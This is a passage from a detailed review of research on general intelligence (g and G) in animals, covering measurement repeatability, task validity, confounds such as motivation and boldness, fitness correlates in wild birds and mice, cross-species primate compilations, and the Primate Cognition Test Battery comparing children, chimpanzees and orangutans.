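observed correlation = true correlation × √(R₁R₂)

The true correlation is the one between the animals' lasting levels on the two tasks. If a single general ability completely determines those levels, the true correlation is 1, but if each task has a repeatability (R) of 0.25, the observed correlation will be only 0.25. If the true correlation is 0.6, the observed one will be 0.15. With 30 animals, a correlation has to reach about 0.36 to be statistically significant, so a study of two such tasks would usually fail to detect a general ability even if it completely determined the animals' lasting levels. An 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.25 would require about 120 animals.

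To correct the average correlation of 0.185 from Poirier and colleagues for low repeatability, we divide it by the repeatability, R. With an R of 0.28, the result is 0.66, well above the usual correlations between human IQ tests. With an R of 0.15, it is 1.23, which is impossible for a correlation. The tasks in their collection may have been more repeatable than average, or the formula's main assumption may be wrong. It assumes that an animal's good and bad days on one task are unrelated to its good and bad days on the other, but an animal that is ill or frightened during a week of testing will do badly on everything it takes that week. Its scores then fall together even though no lasting ability connects them. Low repeatability is therefore not enough reason to assume that noise is hiding a strong general factor.

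The usual remedy is to test each animal several times and average the scores. If a single run has repeatability R, the average of n runs has a repeatability of nR/(1 + (n − 1)R), which is 0.75 for nine runs with an R of 0.25. But animals remember the task. Cauchoix and colleagues found an average R of 0.42 in studies with two or three repetitions and 0.22 in studies with seven to eighty, possibly because practice brings every animal to the same level of performance. Averaging seven runs would still raise repeatability from 0.22 to 0.66, but the later runs may not measure the same thing as the first.

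A repeatable score can still measure the wrong thing. *Long-term repeatability of cognitive performance* treats high repeatability as a sign that scores are robust to differences in experience, motivation, persistence and energy reserves. That reasoning works for passing states like hunger but not for lasting traits like timidity, because a timid animal that avoids the apparatus every time will score low every time. *A large-scale study across the avian clade identifies ecological drivers of neophobia*, on birds' fear of new things, reports a repeatability (R) of 0.52 for their reactions to a new object. *A behavioural syndrome, but less evidence for a relationship with cognitive traits* reports an R of 0.22 to 0.60 for activity, boldness and exploration in one research population, and 0.13 to 0.26 for the repeatable cognitive measures in the same population.

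### Tests of one ability that disagree

A task has construct validity if it measures the ability its designers intended. Researchers can check whether different tests of the same ability correlate with each other, and whether they correlate less with tests of other abilities. In *Comparative psychometrics*, Völter, Tinklenberg and colleagues (2018) applied the first check to inhibitory control, the ability to hold back an impulse. Researchers often compare this ability across species.

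A re-analysis covered 192 animals of 15 species that had taken two tasks like those in the tamarin battery. In one, they had to reach around a transparent cylinder to get food. In the other, they had to look under a new cup after repeatedly finding food under another. Animals that chose the right cup did about 18% worse on the cylinder task, although the difference could be due to chance. If they had a true advantage of 35% on the cylinder task, a sample of this size would have had an 81% chance of detecting it.

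However, the cup task had only one trial. A single pass or fail is a very noisy score, so two good tests of the same ability might still look unrelated. The species' average scores on these tasks do correlate, which is a stronger objection. But Völter and colleagues point out that species differences in something like motivation could produce this correlation even if the tasks don't measure the same ability in individuals.

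Their other data came from spider monkeys, capuchins and long-tailed macaques. Three tasks required the monkeys to resist reaching straight for visible food, repeating an old choice or searching the nearest cup. Eight of the nine correlations among these tasks were positive, but only two were significant. A fourth task, waiting for a better reward, correlated negatively with the others in five of nine comparisons. The comparisons included only 5 to 19 monkeys each, but reliably detecting a correlation of 0.3 would take 84.

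Human tests of self-control also correlate weakly with one another. In a meta-analysis of 282 samples and more than 33,000 people, tests of executive functions, the processes that keep behaviour directed at a goal, correlated with one another at an average of 0.15 and with tests of waiting for a reward at 0.11. So the problem may lie partly in the concept of inhibitory control. Dunbar and Shultz's *Self-control has a social role in primates, but not in other mammals* found that the tasks fall into two clusters across primates, one involving strategic self-control and the other more like reasoning about detours or causes. Völter and colleagues also cite an experiment in which New Caledonian crows got much better at the cup task after learning to follow a human hand, but not after practising another supposed test of inhibition, so crows can evidently fail the task because they aren't watching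 the hand.

Great tits show the same lack of agreement. Troisi, Cooke and colleagues (2021), in *No Evidence for Cross-Contextual Consistency in Spatial Cognition or Behavioral Flexibility*, caught 36 wild birds and tested their spatial learning in two places. In a large room, the birds had to learn which of four feeders, set a metre apart, contained food. In their home cages, about half a metre across, they had to learn a location. The two scores did not correlate. Nor did scores on two tests of flexibility, switching to a new feeder and getting a worm out of a transparent cylinder. But at most 28 birds completed both spatial tasks, and a correlation from 28 birds has to exceed 0.37 to be significant. If the tasks' repeatability was only as high as the averages Cauchoix and colleagues report, a significant correlation would have been unlikely even if both tests measured exactly the same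 ability.

Völter, Reindl and colleagues (2022) tried to design better tests in *The structure of executive functions in preschool children and chimpanzees*. They gave 185 children and 55 chimpanzees nine nonverbal tasks, three each for inhibition, working memory and shifting attention. They also checked whether the tasks produced the expected kind of mistake, and most did. For example, on one memory task, having to search a second set of boxes while remembering the first lowered success from 85% to 56% in children and from 60% to 38% in chimpanzees.

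The tasks still did not group as intended, because no function's three tasks shared a separate factor in either species. After the team dropped one task for the children and three for the chimpanzees, a single factor accounted for 16% of the variance in children and 19% in chimpanzees, though it did not include the chimpanzees' inhibition tasks. The team could not tell from the data whether one, two or three factors described the results best. Völter and colleagues suggest that limited repeatability and small samples (only 95 children completed every task) may be to blame. They also suggest that adults show a clearer structure because adult tests are so similar, for instance in requiring reading or arithmetic. If so, part of that structure comes from the format of the tests.

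### Eighty-four batteries from one flock

van Horik, Langley and colleagues (2018), in *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks*, tested how much a general factor depends on which tasks a researcher happens to choose. They reared 200 pheasant chicks under the same conditions and offered them two test sessions a day for about seven weeks. Participation was voluntary, and 31 birds completed all 290 trials.

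The chicks were given nine tasks. They had to tear paper off wells containing mealworms, catch a worm fixed to the jerking hand of a clock, learn which of two positions held food, remember which of ten wells held it, and get a worm out of a transparent tube. They also had to learn which of two colours marked the food and then learn the reverse, first with green and blue and later with yellow and pink. These two sets of tasks differed only in their colours, so a bird that was good at one set should have been good at the other.

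Performance on one task usually did not predict performance on another. Learning the first pair of colours correlated with learning the second at −0.07, and the two reversals correlated at 0.13. The tube task and the first reversal, both standard measures of inhibitory control, correlated at −0.26. Of the 36 correlations between tasks, 20 were positive and 16 negative, with an average of 0.03. Four were significant, but chance alone would produce three or four, because the team applied one-tailed tests in whichever direction each correlation pointed. When all nine tasks were analysed together, the first factor was no larger than random reshuffling of the scores could easily produce.

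The team then analysed each of the 84 possible sets of six tasks from the nine as though it were the whole battery. In 14 sets, the first factor was significantly larger than in reshuffled data, with reported shares of 28.6 to 35.5% of the variance. Other researchers have called factors of that size general intelligence. But six unrelated scores from 31 birds would give a first component of about 28% on average, so the smallest of the 14 factors was close to the average expected by chance.

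Only one of the 84 sets gave a significant factor and met the study's main conditions for factor analysis: enough overlap between tasks, correlations that were, as a whole, distinguishable from zero, and no near-duplicate tasks. Even in that set, the one-factor model's predictions were off by more than 0.05 for 10 of the 15 correlations.

All 14 successful sets include the same three tasks: tearing paper, catching the moving worm and the first colour reversal. These correlate with one another at 0.19, 0.37 and 0.41. Of the 84 sets, 20 contain all three tasks, so a researcher who picked them would have found a significant factor 70% of the time. In the eight successful sets that also include the transparent tube, the tube task has a strong negative loading, meaning that the birds with the highest "general" scores pecked more at the plastic in front of the worm.

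Van Horik and colleagues don't conclude that pheasants lack general intelligence. Their sample was small, and they think 45 to 90 birds would suit nine tasks better. The results have a stronger implication for other test batteries, which usually include only one task per ability. If scores on one colour task don't predict scores on another, a researcher who uses only one can't know what its score represents.

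*A single factor explanation for associative learning performance on colour discrimination problems* (van Horik, Langley and colleagues, 2019) used a larger sample of 111 birds from the same flock, all of which had completed the four colour tasks. This time a single factor passed the comparison with reshuffled data. The paper reports that it explains 36% of the variance, but that figure corresponds to the first component, and the loadings imply about 18% for the factor itself. Much of this comes from one correlation of 0.285, between learning to tell green from blue and learning the reversal. Performance in learning the two colour pairs still correlated at only 0.06. The team named the factor *a*, for associative learning, because every task required the birds to connect a colour with food. Another team using slightly more varied tasks could have reported similar numbers as *g*.

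### Motivation, fear, rearing and attention

A non-cognitive factor is anything other than cognition that changes a score. Such factors can create a general factor within a species, just as fear can create one between species. If eagerness for food accounts for 20% of the variance in every score, it alone makes every pair of tasks correlate at 0.2.

Traits like boldness can also hide a general factor. Suppose a common ability accounts for 20% of the variance in each of two tasks, and boldness accounts for another 20% but helps in one task and hurts in the other. The ability contributes 0.2 to the correlation and boldness contributes −0.2, so the correlation is zero. This may have happened with the pheasants. Van Horik and colleagues suggest that some birds act fast, which helps them catch a moving worm, but keep pecking when a barrier blocks the way.

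Schubiger, Fichtel and Burkart (2020), in *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals*, review how much these factors matter, mainly in primates. Long-tailed macaques that were more anxious, as measured by how long they reacted to a loud noise, did worse at reversal learning. Bolder chimpanzees and orangutans did better on some tasks about objects but not on social ones, while shyer ruffed lemurs did better on social tasks. Dougherty and Guillette (2018), in *Linking personality and cognition*, found in a meta-analysis that personality and learning are related but that the direction of the relationship varies greatly. Bold animals learned faster when researchers measured boldness by reactions to a predator, but not when they measured it by reactions to a new object or food. Researchers therefore can't apply one standard correction for boldness.

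How an animal is reared can affect its test performance for years. Chimpanzees that had spent their first two years in impoverished conditions did worse at reversal learning as adults, even though all the animals in the study had lived at the same facility for the previous six years. Orangutans with more experience of people were better at using tools to get honey out of a box. But Hopkins's team found little difference between mother-reared and nursery-reared chimpanzees on 13 tasks. Rearing is an even bigger problem in comparisons between species. *The mismeasure of ape social cognition* argues that researchers almost never match the backgrounds of their samples, and rarely even use similar procedures, especially when one of the species is human.

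Small changes in a task can have large effects too. Marmosets remembered the location of food better when they had nine containers to choose from than when they had two. A guess succeeds half the time with two containers but only one time in nine with nine, so a monkey choosing between two has little reason to concentrate. Baboons and long-tailed macaques were better at picking the larger of two quantities when the experimenter used tokens instead of raisins, presumably because the sight of food makes it harder to choose carefully, but capuchins were better with food.

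Some of these effects concern ecological validity, which is whether a task reflects the problems an animal meets outside the test. Apes had trouble pushing food through a tube with a trap in it, but did better when the tube was wide enough for them to rake the food towards themselves. Both versions posed the same causal problem, so a low score on the original would have made the apes look worse at understanding causes than they were.

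Schubiger and colleagues nevertheless conclude that non-cognitive factors cause little error if researchers control them. In their view, emotion and motivation affect scores mainly through attention, and an experimenter can see whether an animal is attending. Easily upset marmosets completed fewer trials of a hidden-object task but did not score worse, because the experimenters stopped the session when an animal stayed agitated and excluded trials in which it wasn't attending. The team also recommends offering more than two choices and letting each animal get used to the apparatus.

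This strict approach could bias the sample towards eager animals. The selection can be severe, as in the pheasant study, where only 31 of 200 birds finished. Schubiger and colleagues have some evidence that such selection does little harm. When researchers gave slow or reluctant marmosets and squirrel monkeys extra time, those animals did as well as the willing ones. Schubiger and colleagues acknowledge that this may not apply to other species.

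Their reply is convincing for factors that come and go during testing. It is less convincing for early deprivation or a lasting fear of humans, whose effects can persist across sessions even in an attentive animal. The best protection against this problem is to measure such traits separately, as Matzel's team did when it found that the general factor in mice was unrelated to direct measures of fear. Schubiger and colleagues also argue that a battery designed to look for *g* doesn't need each task to isolate one ability, as long as each measures some aspect of cognition. That is reasonable for detecting a common factor, but a researcher who wants to call the factor intelligence needs to know what the tasks have in common. The pheasants' factor could be associative learning or fast pecking.

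### Scores and success in the wild

A test has predictive validity if its scores predict something other than test scores, as IQ scores predict performance at school and work. For wild animals, the obvious outcomes to predict are survival and reproduction, and biologists have begun to test animals whose lives they can follow.

In one of the first such studies, Rachael Shaw and colleagues gave six tasks to no more than 20 wild New Zealand robins and found a general factor about as large as those in the successful pheasant sets. Only 4 of the 15 correlations between tasks exceeded 0.3. Tasks involving locations had high loadings, perhaps because robins store food and have to find it again. Shaw's team later found that males with better spatial memory raised more young, but found no such relationship in females. Because that result concerns only one ability, it doesn't show that the general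 factor predicts anything.

The best evidence for a benefit comes from Australian magpies. In 2018 Benjamin Ashton and colleagues gave wild magpies four tasks: learning which colour marked food, relearning when the colours were switched, remembering a location and getting around a transparent barrier. Birds from larger groups had higher general scores, and females with higher scores reproduced more successfully. In repeated tests of young birds, the advantage of living in a large group appeared as they grew up, which suggests that social life improves cognition.

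Magpie scores also depend on the time of year. *Aggressive interactions influence cognitive performance in Western Australian magpies* (2024) reports that scores were repeatable overall but not between the breeding and non-breeding seasons of 2020. A score from the non-breeding season may therefore be a poor guide to a bird's ability in the breeding season.

Southern pied babblers, which live in groups in the Kalahari, gave the opposite result. Soravia, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *General cognitive performance declines with female age*, tested 38 wild birds on learning which shade of lid covered a mealworm, learning the reverse, and walking around a transparent barrier. One factor explained 59.5% of the variance in scores. If the three tasks were unrelated, the first factor would explain about 42% on average in a sample of 38 birds, so the result is well above chance. In more than ten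 years of breeding records, birds with lower general scores produced more fledglings a year.

Soravia and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off in which a brain that learns faster uses energy that could otherwise go into reproduction. But age may partly explain the result. Scores declined with age in females but not in males. Older females also tended to produce more fledglings than younger ones, so some of the low scorers could have been experienced mothers.

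The scores were also noisy. A bird passed once it made six correct choices in a row, and a bird picking lids at random would do that within the 120-trial limit about 60% of the time. Noise of this kind tends to weaken a relationship rather than reverse it, so it doesn't explain why the relationship was negative. The study handled motivation better, measuring each bird's weight, foraging efficiency and delay before approaching the task.

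Results from other animals also conflict. Male satin bowerbirds that are better at solving problems mate more often, but a study of the related spotted bowerbird found no such relationship. Fruit flies that learn faster have shorter lives. *Cognitive performance is linked to survival in free-living African striped mice* followed 143 wild mice after testing their attention, problem solving, learning, reversal and inhibitory control. Mice that did better at problem solving and inhibitory control survived longer, and surviving males were better at reversal. A composite score for general intelligence did not predict survival, so combining the tasks into one number hid these relationships.

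A positive relationship doesn't prove validity either, because, as Völter and colleagues noted in 2018, a healthy animal may both score better and live longer whether or not the task measures the intended ability. Age could similarly produce a negative relationship among the babblers. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to measure health and age alongside cognition in far larger samples, and preferably change cognition experimentally, as Matzel's team did with working memory in mice.

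An animal can be more capable and still leave fewer offspring, because capability has drawbacks and its habitat may favor other traits. A babbler with a high score is therefore not necessarily bad at learning. But the mixed correlations with reproduction do undermine a scale on which more is assumed to be better in general. Calling one animal "more intelligent" than another suggests that it will do better at whatever it has to do, and the field studies support that only for particular abilities in particular species, sometimes in one sex. For IQ, researchers can cite results at school and work as outside evidence that higher scores are useful. Nobody can yet do the same for a general factor in animals, since its relationship to reproduction is positive in female magpies and negative in babblers.

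## Species scores compiled from published observations and experiments

Researchers find a much stronger general factor when they compare species instead of individuals. No laboratory has given one test battery to sixty species of primate, so these studies compile scores for each species or group of species from decades of published work. Two teams did this, one using experiments on captive animals and the other counting reports of clever behaviour.

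### Ranks from experiments

In *Do some taxa have better domain-general cognition than others?*, Deaner, van Schaik and Johnson (2006) searched the literature up to February 2001 for experiments that found differences between kinds of primate. They ended up with 30 procedures covering nine types of problem, such as moving food around an obstacle, working out which of several crossed strings leads to food, and picking the odd one out of three objects. Within each procedure, they ranked genera (groups of closely related species, such as the macaques). They excluded infants and animals reared in isolation, and pooled results from different laboratories only if the procedures were nearly identical.

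The resulting table has 24 genera and 30 procedures, but only 113 of its 720 cells contain a rank. With so many gaps, the team avoided factor analysis and fitted a model in which three things add up to a genus's performance on a procedure:

performance = general ability + special strength on that type of problem + error

If spider monkeys were good only at string problems, for example, their second term for those problems would be large. None of these special strengths differed reliably from zero, and they accounted for less than a seventh as much variation as the error did.

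Ranking by general ability alone ordered 194 of 229 pairs of genera correctly, or 85%. Later papers, including *A Modular Mind?* (Amici, Barney and colleagues, 2012), report this as 85% of the variance, but the share of pairs ordered correctly is a different quantity. Guessing would get half the pairs right. If scores are normally distributed, an axis that explains a quarter of the variance orders 67% of pairs correctly, and one that explains half orders 75%. By the same conversion, 85% of pairs would mean about 79% of the variance. Even 79% is too high, because the team left out procedures that found no differences, did not count ties, and checked the ordering against the same comparisons it had used to build it.

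Three of the 30 procedures supply 144 of the 229 pairs. In one of the three, a test of memory for hidden food, seven of the 12 genera had only one animal each. Baboons came second on that test but last of ten on string problems, which tested only one baboon. Still, several checks supported the result. When Deaner and colleagues dropped procedures so that no animal counted twice, ranking by general ability gave the correct order for 89% of the remaining pairs. When they included only older animals, the figure was 80%.

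The ordering is coarse. Great apes did better than every other group. Old World monkeys, such as macaques and baboons, did better than prosimians (lemurs, lorises and their relatives), but that difference was no longer significant after correction for the number of comparisons. No other difference between groups was significant.

### Counts of reported behaviour

In *The evolution of primate general and cultural intelligence*, Reader, Hager and Laland (2011) searched more than 4,000 articles from a 75-year period and counted reports of four behaviours in each species: innovation, social learning, tool use, and extractive foraging (getting at hidden or embedded food). They looked for keywords such as "novel" for innovation and "traditional" for social learning. They took counts of a fifth behaviour, tactical deception, from an existing compilation. In all, 62 species had at least one report.

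Raw counts partly reflect how much researchers study a species. If scientists publish ten times as much about one monkey species as about another that behaves identically, the first will have about ten times as many reports of tool use and every other behavior counted. All the counts would then correlate, and the first component would measure how much primatologists study each species. To correct for this, the team fitted a line relating each species' number of reports to the number of articles about it in the *Zoological Record*, an index of publications on animals. A species' score was its distance above or below that line, so a species with more reports than expected for its number of articles scored above zero.

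All ten correlations between the corrected measures were positive, ranging from 0.51 to 0.74. Their average was 0.60, more than three times the average of 0.185 that Poirier's team found within species. The first component explained 65% of the variance, compared with the 20% it would explain if the five measures were unrelated.

The component's share of the variance fell to 47% when the team added diet breadth, the percentage of fruit in the diet and group size, using the 44 species with complete data. The share fell because the new measures loaded weakly on the component (0.32, 0.13 and −0.05), not because the component itself was weaker. Judging by the loadings, it still accounted for 65% of the variance in the five original measures.

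Fernandes, Woodley and te Nijenhuis (2014), in *Differences in cognitive abilities among primates are concentrated on G*, reported a similar result for 69 species, with one factor explaining 61.7% of the variance. But they used the same counts, so this is a re-analysis and not an independent replication. They also kept reports that fitted more than one category, such as the invention of a new tool, most of which Reader and colleagues had removed. They argued that a general ability would produce exactly such cases. But keeping these reports favours a general factor, because the same event raises several counts together. A chimpanzee that invents a way of fishing for termites with a stick, for example, adds one each to innovation, tool use and extractive foraging.

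Their new finding was that species differ most on the abilities with the highest loadings. Tool use had the highest loading and the largest average difference between species, while tactical deception was lowest on both. Across the five abilities, loadings and differences correlated at 0.985. They conclude that evolution has acted mainly on general intelligence. But noise could produce the same pattern. If observers rarely report a behaviour, most species will have similar counts and chance will strongly affect them, which lowers both the differences and the loading.

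Fernandes and colleagues also found that abilities with higher loadings evolved faster (a correlation of 0.81) and that close relatives resembled each other less on those abilities (−0.72). They treated the 69 species as the sample size when testing these correlations. But each correlation has only five data points, one per ability, so it would have to exceed 0.88 in either direction to be significant.

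### Why averages give a strong factor

Suppose three species, each with four members, average 2, 5 and 8 on each of two tasks. The members of the first species score 1 and 1, 1 and 3, 3 and 1, and 3 and 3, so their scores on the two tasks are uncorrelated. The other two species have the same pattern around 5 and 8. There is no g within any species, but the species averages on the two tasks are perfectly correlated, so G is as strong as it can be.

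Averaging also reduces noise. In the example, members of a species differ from their average with a standard deviation of 1. If it were 3, the correlation across individual animals from all three species would be 6/(6 + 9), or 0.40, where 6 is the variance between species and 9 the variance within them. If a researcher tested nine animals of each species and averaged their scores, the variance within species would be divided by nine, and the averages would correlate at about 6/(6 + 1), or 0.86.

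The choice of species matters just as much. If the three species had true averages of 4, 5 and 6, the variance between them would be only 0.67, and the averages of nine animals would correlate at about 0.40. Burkart and colleagues note that in real samples, a set of primates ranging from great apes to prosimians will give a larger share of variance than the same number of species from one genus. Comparing the 65% across primates with the roughly 40% among people therefore can't show that general intelligence matters more between species than between people.

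### Research effort, ancestry and procedures

The correction for research effort adjusts for how much scientists write about a species, but not for what they look for. Many people study chimpanzees because they expect to see tools, traditions and deception. If they report these more readily in chimpanzees than in lemurs, all five of the chimpanzees' corrected scores will still be too high. An error in the article count would also push all five scores in the same direction, because each is corrected with the same count.

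Reader and colleagues tested both possibilities. They got equivalent results when they left out the great apes and when they used five independent measures of research effort. They also point out that if observers underrated prosimians, prosimians should have scored significantly lower than monkeys, and they did not. These checks make it unlikely that research effort produced the whole factor.

A few exceptional species could still account for much of the correlation among the measures. According to *Brains, innovations, tools and cultural transmission in birds, non-human primates*, three genera supply 96% of recorded tool use in primates: chimpanzees and bonobos, orangutans, and capuchin monkeys. Even after correction for research effort, their rates are two to five standard deviations above the primate average. Suppose that five of 62 species score three standard deviations higher than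 the rest on all five measures, and that the measures are otherwise unrelated. Every pair of measures would then correlate at about 0.40, and the first component would explain 52% of the variance. Leaving out the great apes only partly tests this explanation, because the capuchins remain. Fernandes's team still found a strong factor after taking logarithms of the counts, which reduces the influence of extreme species, but that analysis included the double-counted reports.

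Closely related species are not independent observations, so researchers usually correct for ancestry with a method called independent contrasts, which compares changes between branches of the evolutionary tree instead of the species themselves. For example, it tests whether the branch that gained more in tool use after a split also gained more in social learning. This correction reduced the component's share in Reader's data from 65% to 53%, still far above the 20% expected from unrelated measures, so ancestry explains part of the component but not most of it.

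Reader and colleagues infer that high scores evolved at least four times, in capuchins, baboons, macaques and apes. Capuchins are New World monkeys, which are more distantly related to humans than baboons and macaques are, so a high score doesn't indicate that a species is closely related to humans.

Experiments raise a different problem, because species may respond differently to being tested. Locurto (2017), in *G and g*, argues that this undermines the search for G. Amici and colleagues add that the compiled studies probably did not use the same procedures for every species, and that replacing individual scores with ranks may inflate the general factor. Deaner's team had already partly addressed the differences in procedure by ranking genera only against others tested the same way. But genera still differed in which procedures they were given, and macaques, which appear in 23 of the 30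 procedures, often provide the only link between them. The langurs' place on the scale, for instance, depends entirely on one experiment, in which four langurs did better than six macaques at learning which of two stones hid food.

Deaner and colleagues argue that a bias could explain their results only if it favoured the same genera in nine types of problem. They consider two possible sources of bias, manual skill and eyesight. Animals with more skilful hands do tend to score higher, but many of the tasks only required an animal to uncover one of two food wells, which nearly all of them could do before testing began. Poor eyesight might explain some of the prosimians' low scores, but not why great apes did better than macaques, whose eyesight is about as good. Since every task was visual, the team accepts that the ability may be general only within vision.

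Combining results from nine types of problem works well against biases that come from a particular apparatus. It works less well against lasting differences in temperament, such as fear of people, which could affect all nine. The team excluded some animals that did not attempt a task, but less obvious differences in motivation would remain. Counts of behaviour don't depend on laboratory tests, but they miss abilities that animals have and don't use. Rooks use tools in captivity but apparently not in the wild, so a count of wild tool use would give them zero.

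### How well the measures agree

The best reply to these objections is that the two scores are correlated even though they come from different sources. There is no obvious reason for field reports and laboratory tests to be biased in the same way. Across 18 genera, Reader and colleagues found a correlation of 0.60 between the score from reports and Deaner's score from experiments (36% of the variance). After they corrected for ancestry, the correlation was 0.48 (23% of the variance) and barely significant.

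The two scores agree, but not closely. Scores that correlate at 0.60 put about 70% of pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by guessing. Both sets of scores clearly separate apes from other primates. The differences among Old World monkeys, New World monkeys and prosimians were not significant in Reader's data or in most of Deaner's comparisons. Older rankings of learning ability agree much more closely with Reader's scores, with correlations of 0.95 and 0.89, but those rankings draw on some of the same experiments as Deaner's scores.

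Brain size is a useful check on the scores because it is not a measure of behaviour. In 2007 Deaner, Karin Isler, Burkart and van Schaik compared the genus scores from the experiments with several brain measures. Researchers had long preferred the encephalization quotient, which is an animal's brain size divided by the size expected for its body. Capuchins have a higher quotient than gorillas, although a gorilla's brain is several times heavier. The team found that absolute brain size predicted the scores best and that the encephalization quotient did not predict them well. Measures of the neocortex, the outer layer of the brain that is especially large in primates, predicted the scores no better than whole-brain size did.

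Reader's counts show a similar pattern. The table shows how much variance each brain measure shares with the general score. The "executive brain" is the neocortex plus the striatum, a region involved in selecting actions.

| Brain measure | Shared variance across species | After correction for ancestry |
|---|---|---|
| Neocortex volume (logarithm) | 55% | 19% |
| Executive brain relative to brainstem | 55% | 25% |
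| Neocortex relative to rest of brain | 35% | 27% |
| Neocortex size beyond that predicted by rest of brain | 1% | 3% |

The first three relationships remain significant after the correction but are much weaker, and they also weaken when the team removes the effect of body mass. Large primates have large brains, but they also tend to live longer and have more time to learn, so a link with absolute brain size doesn't prove that brain tissue is responsible. Brain size supports a rough order, and in later research it also predicted self-control across dozens of species. But it shares only a fifth to a quarter of the variance after the correction, so it is a poor guide to which of two similar monkey species will score higher.

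### One capacity or several

Even a perfectly measured G need not be a single capacity. Memory, tool use and social learning could be separate skills that natural selection favoured in the same lineages. Life in a complicated group, for example, might favour both coordination with others and reasoning by analogy. Deaner and colleagues raise this possibility, and Reader and colleagues concede that their data cannot exclude it. The data do count against the view that each skill evolves independently of the others.

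Burkart's team considers a version in which separate skills are nested, so that each species has all the skills of the species below it and more. This is close to Macphail's condition for a real ranking. The team thinks such nesting is unlikely because they would not expect nested skills to correlate with brain size. That argument isn't convincing, because if each skill needs some brain tissue, a species with more skills should have a bigger brain.

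Deaner's team proposed comparing individuals within a species. If the factor reflects one ability rather than separate skills, individuals that do well on one task should also do well on the others. Studies of individuals have since found mostly weak positive correlations, with conflicting results for chimpanzees, the species near the top of both scales. Burkart and colleagues suspect that these studies are often too small to detect g.

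The test is also not decisive. Finding no g within a species would not prove that G is a bundle of separate skills, because a single capacity might differ greatly between species and hardly at all within them. For example, almost all people can learn a language and no other species can, so language could raise human scores on many tasks without making some people better than others at all of them. Finding a g would not prove that G is a single capacity either, because the processes that make one chimpanzee better than another may not be the ones that make chimpanzees better than lemurs.

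In *G but not g*, a commentary on Burkart's article, Bar-Hen-Schweiger, Schweiger and Henik (2017) accept only G, and look there for the evolutionary continuity of intelligence. Locurto rejects both factors. Woodley of Menie, Fernandes and colleagues (2017) defend both in another commentary, *General intelligence is a source of individual differences between species*, but they acknowledge an anomaly. Although g appears within several species and G appears across species averages, the evidence is ambiguous when researchers analyse individuals from several species together.

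## One test battery given to several species

Compiled scores combine many different procedures. Researchers can avoid this by giving every species the same tasks. *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) introduced a set of 16 such tasks, the Primate Cognition Test Battery. Ten tasks test physical cognition, on scales for space, quantities and causality. The other six test social cognition, on scales for social learning, communication and theory of mind (the ability to work out what others see, want or know). Each subject takes three to five hours to test, spread over several days.

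In the transposition task, for example, three upside-down cups stand in a row in front of the subject. The experimenter shows the subject some food, puts it under one cup and moves the cups. In one version, the cup with the food swaps places with an empty one. In another, the two empty cups then swap places too. In a third, the cup with the food moves twice. The experimenter then slides the cups within reach, and the subject points at one or touches it. Only the first choice counts. A subject that guesses finds the food a third of the time, and one that picks the spot where the food was first hidden fails whenever the food has ended up elsewhere.

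Herrmann and colleagues tested 106 chimpanzees in two African sanctuaries, 32 orangutans in an Indonesian care centre, and 105 German children aged two and a half. The table gives the percentage of correct responses. A dash means that a subject could not succeed by picking at random.

| Scale | Task | Guessing | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space | Remember which two of three cups hold food | 33 | 91 | 95 | 85 |
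| Space | Follow food carried inside a small cup (object permanence) | 33 | 79 | 64 | 60 |
| Space | Follow cups on a turning tray | 33 | 55 | 56 | 46 |
| Space | Follow cups that swap places (transposition) | 33 | 57 | 70 | 47 |
| Quantities | Choose the larger amount | 50 | 71 | 66 | 64 |
| Quantities | Choose the larger amount after an addition | 50 | 64 | 69 | 61 |
| Causality | Find food by the rattle of a shaken cup | 50 | 85 | 61 | 56 |
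| Causality | Find food by the bump it makes under a cover | 50 | 83 | 68 | 64 |
| Causality | Rake in food with a stick (tool use) | – | 23 | 74 | 38 |
| Causality | Pull the cloth or string that will bring food | 50 | 71 | 61 | 63 |
| Social learning | Open a tube after a demonstration | – | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Communication | Find food from a look, a point or a marker | 50 | 84 | 63 | 65 |
| Communication | Show a person which cup holds food | 50 | 72 | 74 | 73 |
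| Communication | Get the attention of a person looking elsewhere | – | 59 | 34 | 26 |
| Theory of mind | Look up when a person looks up (gaze following) | – | 45 | 22 | 17 |
| Theory of mind | Find food from a person's failed attempt to get it (intentions) | 50 | 85 | 59 | 56 |

### Children and apes

Children and chimpanzees both averaged 68% in the physical domain, and orangutans 59%. In the social domain, children averaged 74%, chimpanzees 36% and orangutans 33%. Species can be compared within each domain, but the chimpanzees' lower social score doesn't mean that they are worse at social problems than at physical ones, because guessing alone would score about 40% in the physical domain and less than 20% in the social one.

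If humans differed from apes only in general processes such as memory and speed of learning, the children should have led by about the same amount in both domains. Herrmann and colleagues therefore reject that view in favour of the cultural intelligence hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, humans evolved special skills for learning from and communicating with other people, and those skills later give them most of their other advantages, such as mathematics.

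The domain averages make the contrast between the social and physical domains look sharper than it is. Each scale counts for a third of its domain, however few tasks it has. Social learning has only one task, with three trials, yet it accounts for two thirds of the children's lead over the chimpanzees in the social domain. Averaged over the other two scales, the lead is 20 points instead of 38. The tie in the physical domain depends on one task, which consisted of a single trial with a stick. Without that task, children lead chimpanzees by 73% to 67%, because they did better on all three of the other causality tasks. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge this pattern and suggest that humans may specialise in understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts.

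The chimpanzees still did significantly better than the children at transposition, addition and tool use. Clumsy hands might explain the children's trouble with the stick in the tool-use task, but not their lower scores on the other two tasks. Herrmann and colleagues chose two-and-a-half-year-olds because schooling had not yet influenced them. The tie is therefore between toddlers and chimpanzees whose average age was ten, and it is little evidence of how far apart adult humans and chimpanzees are.

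In *The mismeasure of ape social cognition*, David Leavens, Kim Bard and William Hopkins object to such comparisons of social ability. They draw on Stephen Jay Gould's argument, made about intelligence comparisons between human groups, that scores depend on environment, preparation and the test setting. They argue that researchers who claim humans are socially more intelligent than apes have compared Western Europeans with captive apes that had little contact with European ways of interacting. Every day at home, a German two-year-old sees people point at things and demonstrate how they work. The two groups differ in both species and upbringing, so either could explain a difference in their scores.

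Upbringing affects these skills. Schubiger and colleagues cite a study in which infant chimpanzees from an enriched nursery did better at cooperation and joint attention (attending to something with a partner) than infants from a standard one.

Herrmann and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. Their apes had grown up in close contact with people, in some of the richest environments available to captive apes, and were bolder than the children with new people and objects. Boldness did not correlate with social scores. Earlier studies using the same social tasks had found no significant effect when a member of the subject's own species replaced the human partner.

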